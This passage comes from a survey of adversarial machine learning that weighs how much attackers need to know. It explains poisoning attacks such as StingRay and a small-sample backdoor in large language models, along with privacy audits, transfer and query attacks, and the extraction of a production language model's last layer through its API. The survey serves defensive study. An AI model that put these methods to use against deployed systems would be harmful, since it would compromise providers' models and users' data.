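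The analysis treats the patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic as normal, and the attacker exploits this. Adding junk traffic in uneven amounts along one route makes that route vary more than it should. The analysis then counts this variation as normal, so a later flood along the same route no longer stands out.

To do this efficiently, the attacker has to know something about the traffic the detector is learning from. The locally informed attacker from the previous section, who raised the share of missed floods to 28%, could see only the link where the junk entered. Such an attacker is realistic, since anyone who has broken into an entry point can watch the traffic there. That traffic is part of the training data, and the network's operators can't hide it from that attacker by guarding their records.

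Their defence replaced the ordinary measure of variation with one based on medians, which a minority of extreme values can't easily shift, and adjusted the threshold for raising an alarm. They report that this substantially reduced the effect of the junk. The improvement comes from how the detector treats odd data, so it doesn't depend on the attacker's ignorance.

### Varying one kind of knowledge at a time

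Suciu and colleagues object to the habit of testing only the strongest attacker. If no real attacker is that strong, they argue, the results give an inaccurate picture of the danger. Their alternative describes an attacker along four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL:

- Features: which of the features the attacker can see.
- Algorithm: how much the attacker knows about the learning algorithm.
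- Instances: which training examples the attacker has.
- Leverage: which features the attacker can change.

They then weakened the attacker along one dimension at a time. Their poisoning attack, StingRay, is designed to get one chosen item misclassified, for example so that a malicious Android app gets past a malware detector. The attacker takes harmless apps that resemble the malicious one, adds a few of the malicious app's features to each, and lets the detector's builders collect and label them. Unlike the attacker in Biggio and colleagues' study, this one can't choose the labels, so the altered apps must still look harmless. The researchers checked this by submitting altered apps to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. Of 11,847 apps built from ones that VirusTotal still considered harmless, 89% passed.

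When the attacker had full knowledge, StingRay succeeded in half of its attempts against the malware detector, using 77 poisoned apps on average and hardly affecting the detector's accuracy on other apps. When the attacker could see only 20% or 60% of the features, StingRay succeeded at most 12% of the time.

Hiding the training examples also helped, but less. The attack worked better when the attacker had more of the detector's training set. Suciu and colleagues explain that a poisoned example relies on nearby genuine examples to pull the classifier the attacker's way. If the attacker builds it from an app that the victim never trained on, that support is missing. They suspect the same cause explains why an attacker targeting an image classifier did worse after getting more pictures that the victim had never trained on. Even so, the attack on the image classifier transferred "surprisingly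 well" from the attacker's copy to the real one, and they concluded that keeping the training examples secret "provides limited resilience".

The attacker's control over the features sometimes mattered more than their knowledge. One of the systems predicted which organisations would suffer a data breach, partly from blacklists of misbehaving computers. An attacker with full knowledge succeeded in 63% of attempts when they had wide influence over the blacklist features, and in 5% when their influence was limited. This evidence suggests that a designer who had to choose would do better to draw features from sources that an attacker can't tamper with than to hide the data.

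### Poisoning defences when the data is known

Suciu and colleagues point out that RONI assumes the training set is secret. An attacker who has the training set, or something close to it, can estimate how much harm each poisoned example does and submit only those whose effect is small. The StingRay attack does this, and its examples cause the error together, whereas RONI evaluates each one separately.

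The researchers compared the defences on only 97 successful attacks against the malware detector, because RONI took too long on the rest. RONI flagged none of the poisoned apps. The researchers also built a stronger version that knows in advance which item the attacker is targeting, which no real defender would know, and it reversed only 15% of the attacks. They say their attack beats RONI without breaking the secrecy that RONI assumes. But the attacker in this test was fully informed, so the test shows only that RONI fails when the attacker knows the data. The experiments with less informed attackers did not include RONI.

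In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) assumed that the attacker has all the clean data and knows the defence, because they considered it poor practice to rely on secrecy. They studied defences that first remove outliers, meaning training examples unusually far from the rest, and then train on what remains. For these defences, they calculated an approximate upper limit on the damage that any attack could do with a given share of poisoned data. They also presented an actual attack that often came close to this limit.

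The answer depended on the dataset. Two image tasks held up well even with a simple defence, but on a set of film reviews that the classifier had to sort into praise and criticism, 3% poisoned data could raise the error from 12% to 23%. A designer can use a calculation like this without guessing what the attacker has read. However, it depends on assumptions, including that the dataset is large and that outliers in the clean data have little influence on the model.

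A year later the same three researchers, in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), designed attacks to get past several common outlier detectors. With 3% poisoned data, the attacks raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24% and the film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%. The same detectors had stopped older attacks that weren't designed to evade them, so the earlier tests had mostly measured whether attackers knew about the detectors.

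Some attacks on large language models seem to need very little knowledge of the training data, so the assumption matters less for them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Such an attacker doesn't need to know what else is in the training set, or even how big it is. The result concerns simple backdoors, and an attack with a subtler aim may well depend more on the surrounding data, as StingRay does.

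### Privacy: every record but one

In privacy research, the attacker tries to learn about the training data. Assuming that the attacker already knows nearly all of it makes it possible to make a privacy guarantee to each individual.

Suppose a hospital publishes the average of 1,000 patients' test results, each a number between 0 and 1. An attacker who knows 999 of them can multiply the average by 1,000, subtract the 999 known results, and get the last one exactly. The hospital can't rule this out, because it doesn't know what its patients have told other people or what other databases contain.

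The usual remedy is differential privacy, which Huang and colleagues define as follows. A mechanism M takes a database and returns a partly random answer, which could be an average or all the weights of a trained model. Two databases D₁ and D₂ are neighbours if they differ in one record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every possible answer t,

Pr(M(D₁) = t) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D₂) = t).

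Changing one person's record can therefore make any answer at most e^ε times as likely. The smaller ε is, the less the answer can depend on that person. Many practical methods use a looser version that adds a small probability, δ, to the right-hand side of the inequality.

If an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a model's builders used Anna's record rather than another in its place, the odds are 1 to 1. By Bayes' rule, seeing the model multiplies those odds by the ratio of the two probabilities in the definition. At ε = 1 that ratio is at most e, or about 2.72, so the odds become at most 2.72 to 1, and the probability at most 2.72/3.72, or 73%. The ratio is also at least 1/e, so the probability can't fall below 27%. At ε = 0.1 the probability could rise only to 52.5%. At ε = 8 the limit is 99.97%, which is too high to guarantee Anna any meaningful privacy.

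Even knowing all the other 999 records doesn't help the attacker get round this. The attacker then knows which two databases to compare, the 999 plus Anna's record and the 999 plus the alternative, but these are neighbours, and the inequality holds for every pair of neighbours.

In the hospital example, changing one result moves the average by at most 1/1,000. A common method adds random noise from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero. The spread of the noise is that maximum change divided by ε. At ε = 1 the spread is 0.001, so the published average is still accurate to about two decimal places. The attacker multiplies it by 1,000 and subtracts the 999 known results as before. But this also multiplies the noise by 1,000, giving it a spread of 1, as wide as the whole range of possible results, so the attacker gets a very poor estimate of the last patient's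 result.

Huang and colleagues consider an attacker with unlimited computing power who simulates the mechanism for every possible value of the missing record and picks the value that best matches the answers received. This attack fails with high probability if ε is small enough and the attacker gets few answers compared with the number of records. It fails even if the attacker chose the other records, so the same guarantee covers someone who tampers with the data to make the model reveal more. Each further answer reduces privacy somewhat, because with enough answers the attacker could average the noise away.

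The guarantee applies to one record at a time. If ten records all reveal the same fact about Anna, the limit on the ratio rises to e^(10ε), or about 22,000 when ε = 1. The noise also reduces accuracy. Members of Huang's group proved that, for the support vector machines described earlier, no method can achieve some combinations of privacy and accuracy.

### Testing a privacy guarantee

A proof of differential privacy gives an upper limit on what leaks. Researchers run audits to find out how much actually leaks, or whether a programmer has made a mistake. An auditor trains a model many times, sometimes with a particular record and sometimes without it, and an attacker guesses each time whether the record was used. If the attacker guesses that it was used in 60% of the runs with the record and 10% of the runs without it, the ratio of the two rates is 6. If δ = 0, the ratio can't exceed e^ε,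 so ε must be at least ln 6, or about 1.8. Sampling error aside, a claim that ε = 1 would be false.

How much an audit finds depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. In *Adversary Instantiation*, Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021) audited DP-SGD, the usual way to train neural networks with differential privacy, which limits each record's influence and adds noise at every training step. Their strongest attacker could choose the whole dataset and see and interfere with every step, and its success matched the privacy limit proved for DP-SGD. Nobody can therefore prove a tighter limit without assuming a weaker attacker. Attacks under more realistic restrictions found much less. The gap may mean that the guarantee is cautious for ordinary use, or that nobody has yet found the best attack under those restrictions.

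One restriction is to show the attacker only the finished model, as most companies would. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, 2025) found that hiding the intermediate steps gave no extra privacy if the attacker could insert a crafted gradient at every step. When the attacker could do so only at some steps, the proven limit on privacy loss seemed too pessimistic in certain cases. So part of the gap in the 2021 audit came from weak attacks, and part may remain even with stronger ones.

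Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, showed that an attacker who knows all but one training record can recover the missing record, not just guess whether it was there, from some models trained without differential privacy. For simple models such as logistic regression, a formula is enough. Training ends when the pulls of all the records on the weights cancel out, so the attacker can add up the known pulls to find the missing one, and work out the record from it. For neural networks, they trained a second network to turn a model's weights into a picture of the missing training image, and it worked on small image classifiers. Few real attackers will know this much, but such an attack shows that the weights contain the record and that only the attacker's ignorance of the rest of the data protects it.

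Some designers think differential privacy reduces accuracy too much and offer defences that have no proof but are meant to stop realistic attackers. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, re-examined five of these. The original tests had used weak attacks and averaged the results over all records, which hid the few people whose data leaked most. With stronger attacks aimed at the most exposed records, the leakage was about ten times what the designers had reported. None of the five did as well as DP-SGD tuned for high accuracy, even though that tuning left too little noise for a meaningful formal guarantee.

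## How can an outsider attack a model that is kept secret?

A company can hide its model's weights, but users still see the model's decisions and can usually guess what sort of data it was trained on. An attacker with similar data can train a surrogate model. Attacks prepared on the surrogate may also fool the target, which researchers call transfer. An attacker who can see the target's decisions can search for the point where they change, or collect enough of them to build a copy. Sometimes the weights themselves are leaked, stolen or published by the company.

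### How good does a surrogate have to be?

Suppose a linear classifier has 1,000 features, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1. It blocks any input that scores above zero, and the attacker's input scores 1.5. The attacker may change each feature by up to 0.05.

An attacker who knows the weights lowers every feature with a positive weight and raises every feature with a negative one. Each change reduces the score by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Together, the 1,000 changes reduce it by 5, more than three times what the attacker needs.

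An attacker who knows nothing can only choose the directions at random. About half the changes help and half hurt, so they nearly cancel out. The standard deviation of the total is √1,000 × 0.005, or about 0.16. A reduction of 1.5 would be more than nine standard deviations from the average, which in practice never happens.

If the attacker trains a surrogate that gets the sign of 70% of the weights right, 700 changes help and 300 hurt. The net effect is 400 × 0.005 = 2, which is 40% of the full effect, and the input gets through. In this example, any surrogate that gets more than 65% of the signs right is enough. A margin of 3 would raise that threshold to 80%.

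### Why separately trained models share weaknesses

Two spam filters trained on different collections of mail will probably both learn that "prize" suggests spam, because it does in most mail. Their weights will differ, but many will have the same sign. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) worked out how much an attacker gains from this agreement.

Write g for the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input, and ‖g‖ for its length. The attacker may move the input a Euclidean distance ε. If the move is small enough for the loss to rise in a nearly straight line, the best direction is that of g, and the loss rises by ε‖g‖. An attacker who has only a surrogate follows the surrogate's gradient instead, and the target's loss rises by

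ε × ‖g‖ × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point the same way, cos θ is 1 and the attacker loses nothing by not having the weights. If they are at right angles, cos θ is 0 and the surrogate is useless. In the linear example, if the surrogate's weights are also all ±0.1, cos θ is (700 − 300)/1,000 = 0.4, which is the 40% found above.

Transfer therefore depends on how steep the target's loss is and how closely the surrogate's gradient lines up with the target's. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor: how much the surrogate's loss would change if the attacker trained it on a different sample of data. A very flexible surrogate fits the quirks of its training examples, so its loss has many small bumps. The attacker's search may stop at the top of one of these bumps, but the target was trained on other examples and probably has no bump there.

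Demontis and colleagues tested this on pictures of handwritten eights and nines, using six kinds of classifier, each in a simpler and a more complex version. They trained each target on 5,900 pictures and each surrogate on 5,900 different ones. The attacker knew that the features were pixels but never queried the target. On average, attacks built on the simpler surrogates transferred better, and they worked about as well when those surrogates were trained on only a fifth of the pictures. The researchers concluded that an attacker with a small amount of similar data and almost no knowledge of the model could fool most of these classifiers. Their main findings also held for a detector of Android malware, where the attacker could only add features to an app, up to a limit of 30.

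Simplicity helps defenders too. The simpler target models had smaller gradients and were harder to fool than complex ones trained with the same algorithm, but a model that is too simple will perform badly at its ordinary task.

In the poisoning experiments, the best surrogates were generally about as complex as the target. Some attacks prepared on a surrogate did more damage than attacks prepared on the target, because the search for an effective attack is less likely to get stuck at a poor solution on a smoother model.

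Transfer can fail for several reasons. If an attacker changes an input barely enough to fool the surrogate, the target may still classify it correctly, because its boundary lies in a slightly different place. Demontis and colleagues therefore used the full amount of change allowed to make the surrogate as confident as possible in the wrong answer. Transfer also depends on how the target reaches its decisions. Random forests, which take a vote among many decision trees, were easy to fool on the digits, where the attack altered almost every pixel a little. One tree checked whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, so raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028 was enough to change its answer. The forests were much harder to fool on malware, where the attack changed only a few features and was unlikely to affect every tree.

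### Searching for the boundary

An attacker can't measure how closely a surrogate matches the target without querying the target, but many attackers can do so. A spammer, for example, can open an account with the email provider and send himself messages to see which ones arrive.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that attackers know a classifier perfectly, and asked what they could find out for themselves. Their attacker starts with one input that the classifier blocks and one that it lets through, and can submit others to see whether they are blocked. Each input has a score for how undesirable it is to the attacker, such as how far a message departs from the advertisement a spammer wanted to send. The attacker tries to find an input that gets through with a score close to the lowest possible, which doesn't require mapping the whole classifier.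 Lowd and Meek call a classifier learnable if the attacker can always get within a fixed factor of the lowest score, using a number of queries that stays manageable as the number of features grows.

For linear classifiers whose features can take any value, they proved that an attacker can get as close as desired to the smallest change that evades the classifier, provided that the size of a change is measured as a weighted sum of the changes to each feature. The attacker only has to find the feature that moves the score most relative to its weight in that sum.

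Suppose a blocked message scores 0.3 above the blocking threshold, though the attacker can't see the score. The message gets through if the attacker lowers feature A by 3, or feature B by only 0.5. B's weight must therefore be six times A's (0.6 against 0.1), and if both features are equally easy to change, the attacker should change only B. The attacker can find the point where the verdict changes by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. Ten queries narrow that range to about a thousandth of its original size, so 1,000 features take about 10,000 queries.

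A neural network's boundary is curved, so what an attacker learns about one part of it may not hold elsewhere. Some services report the model's confidence in each label, which lets an attacker estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the confidence changes. For a picture of 3,072 numbers, doing this one number at a time takes more than 3,000 queries for a single gradient, though other methods need fewer. If the service returns only the final label, the attacker has to find the boundary by the halving search.

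Randomness makes both methods harder. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2020) excluded query-only attacks from its experiments because earlier work suggested that even a little noise added to the input could stop them. An attacker can reduce the effect of the noise by averaging repeated answers, but halving it takes four times as many queries.

### Surrogates trained on the target's answers

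An attacker can also use queries to train a better surrogate. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) used the target to label a set of inputs and trained a surrogate on those labels. They then made new inputs by shifting the existing ones in the directions where the surrogate's answers changed fastest, used the target to label these too, and repeated the process. The attacker can then prepare attacks on the finished surrogate without sending the target any more queries.

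They tried this on models hosted by three companies. MetaMind's model misclassified 84% of the adversarial examples, Amazon's 96% and Google's 89%. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), from the same group, adds that the researchers didn't know which learning technique Amazon or Google used. Amazon's turned out to be logistic regression, a linear method.

The researchers had created these models in their own accounts, so the results don't show that the companies' own products were equally vulnerable. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) makes this distinction. The earlier experiment used a Google service that let customers train models on their own data, whereas the later attack was on Cloud Vision, which Google had trained on large amounts of its own data.

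Papernot and McDaniel's group also found that the attack got past defences other researchers had proposed. A defence may hide the target's gradients, but it doesn't affect the surrogate's gradients, which the attacker uses instead.

Mahmood and colleagues tested this more widely, on nine defences for image classifiers. The designers had mostly tested them against attackers with white-box access and paid less attention to attackers who train a surrogate. In the new tests, the surrogate was a small network with a different architecture from the undefended target's. The weaker of two attackers had all the training pictures but couldn't query the defended model. The stronger one could query it, and the researchers varied how much of the training data this attacker had.

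For each defence, they measured the share of adversarial examples that the model withstood, and subtracted the share that an undefended model of the same kind withstood. Against an attacker who could query the model and had all its training data, seven of the nine defences raised this share by less than 25 percentage points on each of two sets of pictures. A defence that masks gradients did worse than no defence on the harder set, CIFAR-10, which consists of small colour pictures of animals and vehicles. Under one of the strongest attacks, the defended model withstood 14% of the adversarial examples, compared with 26% for the undefended model.

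The table shows how the same attack on CIFAR-10 grew stronger as the attacker had more data. "Ensemble diversity" combines three networks trained to give varied answers. "Buffer zones" uses eight classifiers, each of which applies its own secret transformation to the picture. It rejects any picture on which the classifiers disagree.

| Attacker's share of the training data | Withstood with no defence | With ensemble diversity | With buffer zones |
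|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | 73% | 99% |
| 25% | 60% | 41% | 97% |
| 50% | 43% | 23% | 95% |
| 75% | 39% | 18% | 94% |
| 100% | 26% | 15% | 93% |

The buffer-zones defence did far better than the others, but it reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures by 17 percentage points. Three of the study's four authors had also helped to design it, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

The value of extra data depended on the task. On pictures of clothing, the undefended model withstood 48% of the attacks when the attacker had 1% of the training data, 14% when the attacker had a quarter of it and 11% when the attacker had all of it. Keeping three-quarters of that training set secret would therefore have achieved very little. Querying the target also helped the attacker. When the attacker had all the training data but couldn't query the target, the undefended model withstood 38% of the attacks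 on CIFAR-10 instead of 26%, and 35% on clothing instead of 11%.

These attackers had part of the actual training set. The study doesn't show how well they would have done with similar pictures from elsewhere, a case Demontis and colleagues tested using digits.

Transfer was also much less reliable when the attacker wanted one particular wrong label. An attacker with all the CIFAR-10 training data but no queries failed 85% of the time at this, compared with 38% when any wrong label would do. So a surrogate may be good enough for a spammer, who only needs messages classified as legitimate, but a poor tool for someone who wants a picture of a cat labelled as a truck.

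### Reading the weights from the answers

An attacker can work out the weights of some models through their APIs, the interfaces that let other programs send inputs to a model and receive its answers. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr and colleagues (2016) did this to models hosted by Amazon and BigML.

Many services returned a confidence along with each verdict. In logistic regression, the confidence p is 1/(1 + e^(−score)), so anyone who sees p can recover the score:

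score = ln(p/(1 − p)).

Suppose the toy spam filter from the first section reports confidences in this way. A message containing only the word "prize" gets a confidence of 95.3%. The formula gives ln(0.953/0.047), or about 3, which is the weight of "prize". Each answer supplies one equation, so an attacker needs 1,001 queries to recover 1,000 weights and a constant. The halving search needed about 10,000 because each verdict revealed much less than a confidence score does.

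Tramèr and colleagues used a different method for decision trees, tracing the paths that inputs take through the tree. They found that withholding confidences, the obvious countermeasure, makes copying less effective, but that attackers who see only labels can still train a copy that may do harm.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes accuracy, where a stolen copy does the task as well as the original, from fidelity, where it gives the same answers on every input, including the original's mistakes. A company that wants a cheap rival product needs accuracy, while an attacker looking for the original's weak points benefits more from fidelity.

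Earlier researchers had extracted small neural networks almost exactly, but their methods don't work on commercial language models, which are far larger and contain components the methods can't handle. These models also take words as input, so an attacker can't change the input by a tiny amount and see how the output responds. Carlini and Paleka's group tried to extract only the last layer.

A language model gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its last layer calculates these scores by multiplying a list of h internal numbers by a matrix W, which has one row for each token and h columns. The vocabulary can contain 100,000 tokens, while h, the model's width, is usually a few thousand. Every list of 100,000 scores is therefore a combination of the same h columns. If h were 2, an attacker could collect two lists of scores from different prompts, find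 that every further list was a combination of those two, and conclude that h is 2. When the researchers tried this on Pythia-1.4B, a published model, the number of independent lists stopped rising at 2,048, the model's true width.

The attacker can use the same lists to recover W only up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix, because the lists show which mixtures of W's columns are possible but not which columns the model uses.

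Commercial services didn't give out complete lists of scores. OpenAI's service returned probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers could raise different tokens in turn until each had appeared in the top five, and so reconstruct the full list.

With OpenAI's permission, researchers recovered the last layer of two of its smaller models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. OpenAI confirmed that the widths they found, 1,024 and 2,048, were correct. They also found the widths of two versions of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, for $200 and $800, but withheld them at OpenAI's request. They estimated that recovering the whole last layer of these two versions would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but didn't try.

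OpenAI and Google both changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. For example, a service can stop users from adjusting scores and seeing probabilities in the same query, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive but still possible. Finlayson and colleagues independently discovered the same weakness, so keeping it secret probably wouldn't have protected the companies for long.

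Carlini and Paleka's group saw no obvious way to extend the attack past the last layer and no immediate practical use for what they had extracted. Other researchers have extracted other parts of language models. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024), a theoretical paper, gives as examples the decoding algorithm, which uses the scores to pick words, and prompts used to adapt a model. An attacker who has these isolated parts is still a long way from having the whole model.

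### Copying what a model does

An attacker who wants a similarly accurate model, and doesn't need the original's weights, can collect many of the original's answers and train another model on them. This is called distillation, and developers also use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models.

By 2026, developers of language models treated unauthorised distillation as a current threat. That February, Anthropic published a post about detecting and preventing it. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes a version in which the attacker uses many accounts.

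Distillation takes many queries, which gives the provider a chance to notice it. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that each query may look ordinary while evidence of copying builds up over a period of traffic. The provider therefore has to watch patterns of use instead of judging each query separately. An attacker can make those patterns harder to see by spreading the queries over many accounts. In 2024, Carlini and Paleka's group were cautious about this kind of monitoring because attackers had often evaded earlier detectors.

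A distilled model may do the same task as the original but have different weak points. An attacker can use it as a surrogate to prepare adversarial examples, and as with any surrogate, its usefulness depends on how closely its gradients align with the target's. Carlini and Paleka's group left open whether stealing exact weights adds much to the danger that distillation already poses.

### Leaked, stolen and published weights

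An attacker who has the weights doesn't need a surrogate or any queries. In the linear example, this attacker shifts the score by the full 5.

Weights are stored in files, and everyone who runs the model needs a copy. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone posted them online for anyone to download. Outsiders could then get the weights without attacking the model, and Meta couldn't recall the copies.

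A stolen model file can still help an attacker after the defender retrains the model. If the new model is trained on much the same data, the old one is likely to be a very good surrogate for it. However, the file may not reveal other defences around the model, such as a separate detector or a limit on how many messages a new account can send.

An attacker can also steal only part of a model. Wei and colleagues (2020), cited by Carlini and Paleka's group, showed that an attacker whose program runs on the same server as a language model can find the sizes of all its hidden layers. Knowing this part of the architecture makes it easier to build a similar surrogate.

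Published weights can expose private models, because companies often build a private model by training a published one further. If a company changes only the last layer, an attacker can download the rest. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2021) studied this case and extracted the private layer.

Attackers can practise on a published model even if it is unrelated to the secret one. Before trying their method on OpenAI's models, Carlini and Paleka's group tested it on six published models, where they could compare the results with the real weights. For five of them, the width they recovered was correct to within one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the attack gave a width of 757 instead of the official 768. The researchers investigated and found that the model was effectively using only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

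## Which secrets may a defence rely on?

Cryptographers publish a cipher's algorithm and protect only the key. A spam filter has no clear equivalent of a key, so designers who want to rely on a secret must choose what to hide and show that they can keep it hidden.

In 2006, Barreno and colleagues suggested some candidates in a part of their paper they called speculative. One was information hiding, which mostly means keeping attackers from learning where the classifier's decision boundary lies. Another was to vary the boundary at random, which makes it harder for an attacker to get one particular input misclassified. Random variation also makes the classifier wrong more often on ordinary inputs, and Barreno and colleagues left open how much to use.

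They also explained why a boundary is hard to hide. Whenever a system tells a user "request denied", the user learns something about the boundary. An attacker who knows the learning algorithm might need only a few probes to find the boundary, while one who has no idea what type of boundary the system uses might need a number proportional to the size of the input space. Hiding the boundary therefore depends largely on hiding the algorithm, which Barreno and colleagues assumed attackers know.

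### A test for secrets

Carlini and colleagues let a defence keep a small secret if its designers can justify it. They generally expect the secret to be easy to replace, with an efficient way to generate a new one after a leak. They also generally expect it to be impossible to extract, so that an attacker who queries the system learns nothing about it.

They discuss cipher keys, fresh randomness and a fixed random vector. The table applies the same conditions to some other company secrets.

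| Secret | Easy to replace? | Safe from queries? |
|---|---|---|
| Key of a good modern cipher | Yes | Yes, as far as anyone knows |
| Model weights | No | No |
| Training set | No | Only in part |
| Fixed random vector added to the output | Yes | No |
| Noise drawn afresh for each input | Yes | Yes |
| Spam filter's blocking threshold | Only within a narrow range | No |
| Language model's system prompt | The wording, but not the rules | No |

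A provider can generate a new cipher key instantly. The cipher must be strong, though, because an eavesdropper can work out the key of a simple substitution cipher from a short message.

To replace a model's weights, the provider has to retrain the model, and the old weights may still make a good surrogate for the new one. Queries can also reveal some models' weights, as the previous section described. A training set is even harder to replace, because users can't supply a different email history. A model's answers can also leak parts of its training set, although differential privacy limits what they reveal about any one record.

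The fixed random vector fails because an attacker who has the model's weights can recover it by subtraction. Suppose an image classifier gives a picture the scores 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0.10 for truck. The provider adds the same secret vector (+0.05, −0.08, +0.03) to all scores before publishing them. The attacker computes the original scores from the weights, sees 0.75, 0.12 and 0.13 in the provider's answer, and subtracts to get the whole vector. After this single query, the attacker can remove the vector from every other answer. If the provider switches to a new vector, the attacker can recover that one with the next query.

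If the provider draws new noise for each input, learning one draw doesn't help the attacker predict the next. Carlini and colleagues accept the draws as a legitimate secret, even when the attacker knows the distribution they come from. The defence may still be weak. An attacker can use a method called expectation over transformation, which averages the gradient over many random draws and follows that average to find a change to the input that works for most draws.

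An attacker can exploit a defence that follows a fixed, public rule. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) describes an attacker who uses a chip's power consumption to infer what kind of picture a neural network on that chip is processing. The defence perturbs the data by such a rule. One of the attacker's models was right 45.5% of the time when trained on unperturbed data, and 56.5% of the time when retrained on data perturbed by the same rule. The researchers think a fresh, secret perturbation for each input would be more likely to hold up.

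A spam filter's threshold is a single number, so the provider can change it in seconds. But the provider can't move it far without blocking real mail or letting spam through, and an attacker can quickly find the new value with the halving search from the previous section. Randomising the threshold slows the search. Barreno and colleagues cite a similar result for digital watermarks, which are hidden marks in media files. Attackers needed more probes to remove the mark when the detector's threshold was random.

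A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before the user's messages to a language model. The company can reword it in minutes, but if the rules stay the same, anyone who has read the old version knows what the new one forbids. Because the prompt is meant to change the model's answers, those answers are bound to reveal something about it. By this test, a company's defences shouldn't depend on its prompt staying secret, though it may have good reasons to keep the prompt private.

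### Measuring a secret in bits

The size of a secret also matters. A secret with N equally likely values contains log₂ N bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of values an attacker may have to try. A secret choice among ten models contains about 3.3 bits. Cipher keys are commonly 128 bits long, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys. An attacker trying a trillion keys per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

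The number of bits in a secret measures how hard it is to guess, but an attacker may not need to guess it. Suppose an email provider has ten spam filters and secretly picks one at random for each message. A message that gets past eight of them will get through 80% of the time, even though the spammer knows none of the 3.3 bits that identify the chosen filter. Separately trained models share many weaknesses, so such messages may not be hard to find. A good cipher doesn't allow this shortcut, because decrypting a message with the wrong key produces nonsense, so no single guess works for most keys.

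Designers can try to make the models less alike. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted models for Enhancing Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2024) trains each model on pictures scrambled with a different key, because earlier work found that attacks transfer less well between such models.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds noise to the input, but its proof of robustness holds even if the attacker knows the whole design. Other researchers had already proposed the method with looser guarantees. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the best possible guarantee for normally distributed noise.

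The method starts with any classifier f. To classify a picture x, the provider makes many copies of it and adds fresh random noise to every colour value in each copy. The noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The provider runs f on all the copies and returns the most common answer.

Suppose f gives the most common answer with probability at least p_A, and any other answer with probability at most p_B. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every picture within a Euclidean distance R of x, where

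R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, that a normally distributed number falls below with probability p. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof works because an attacker who changes the picture only moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. The new cloud overlaps the old one, which limits how differently f can answer on the two. For two classes, Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case over every possible f, in which a change of length d reduces the probability of the original answer to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ). Here Φ turns a number of standard deviations back into a probability. In the example, a change of length 0.5 leaves the original answer with at least 61% of the vote. At 0.64 its share could fall to 50%, and beyond that the verdict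 could change.

This argument doesn't depend on what the attacker knows, so the provider can publish f, its weights and σ. Only the noise for the current input has to be unpredictable, because the provider estimates the probabilities from a sample of noisy copies. An attacker who knew the sample in advance could choose an input for which it gives misleading estimates.

Sampling also weakens the guarantee slightly. If f gives the same answer for 900 out of 1,000 noisy copies, the true probability may be a little below 0.9. To be 99.9% confident, the provider would have to assume about 0.87, which reduces the radius from 0.64 to 0.56. The provider also has to run the classifier 1,000 times for one picture.

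The loss in accuracy is larger. Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and for each radius they chose the noise level that gave the best guaranteed result.

| Radius | Correct, with a guarantee for every change within the radius | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

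A radius of 1.0 is small. It would let an attacker change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. Cohen and colleagues proved that a larger radius can't be guaranteed from p_A and p_B alone, so a stronger guarantee needs more information about f.

The guarantee covers only Euclidean distance. Rotating a picture slightly may change thousands of pixels by a lot and move the picture far outside the radius. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes attempts to extend smoothing to other kinds of change, as well as several negative results about the method. A designer who uses smoothing doesn't need to worry about what the attacker knows, but must still assume correctly what the attacker can change.

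### Defences with a key

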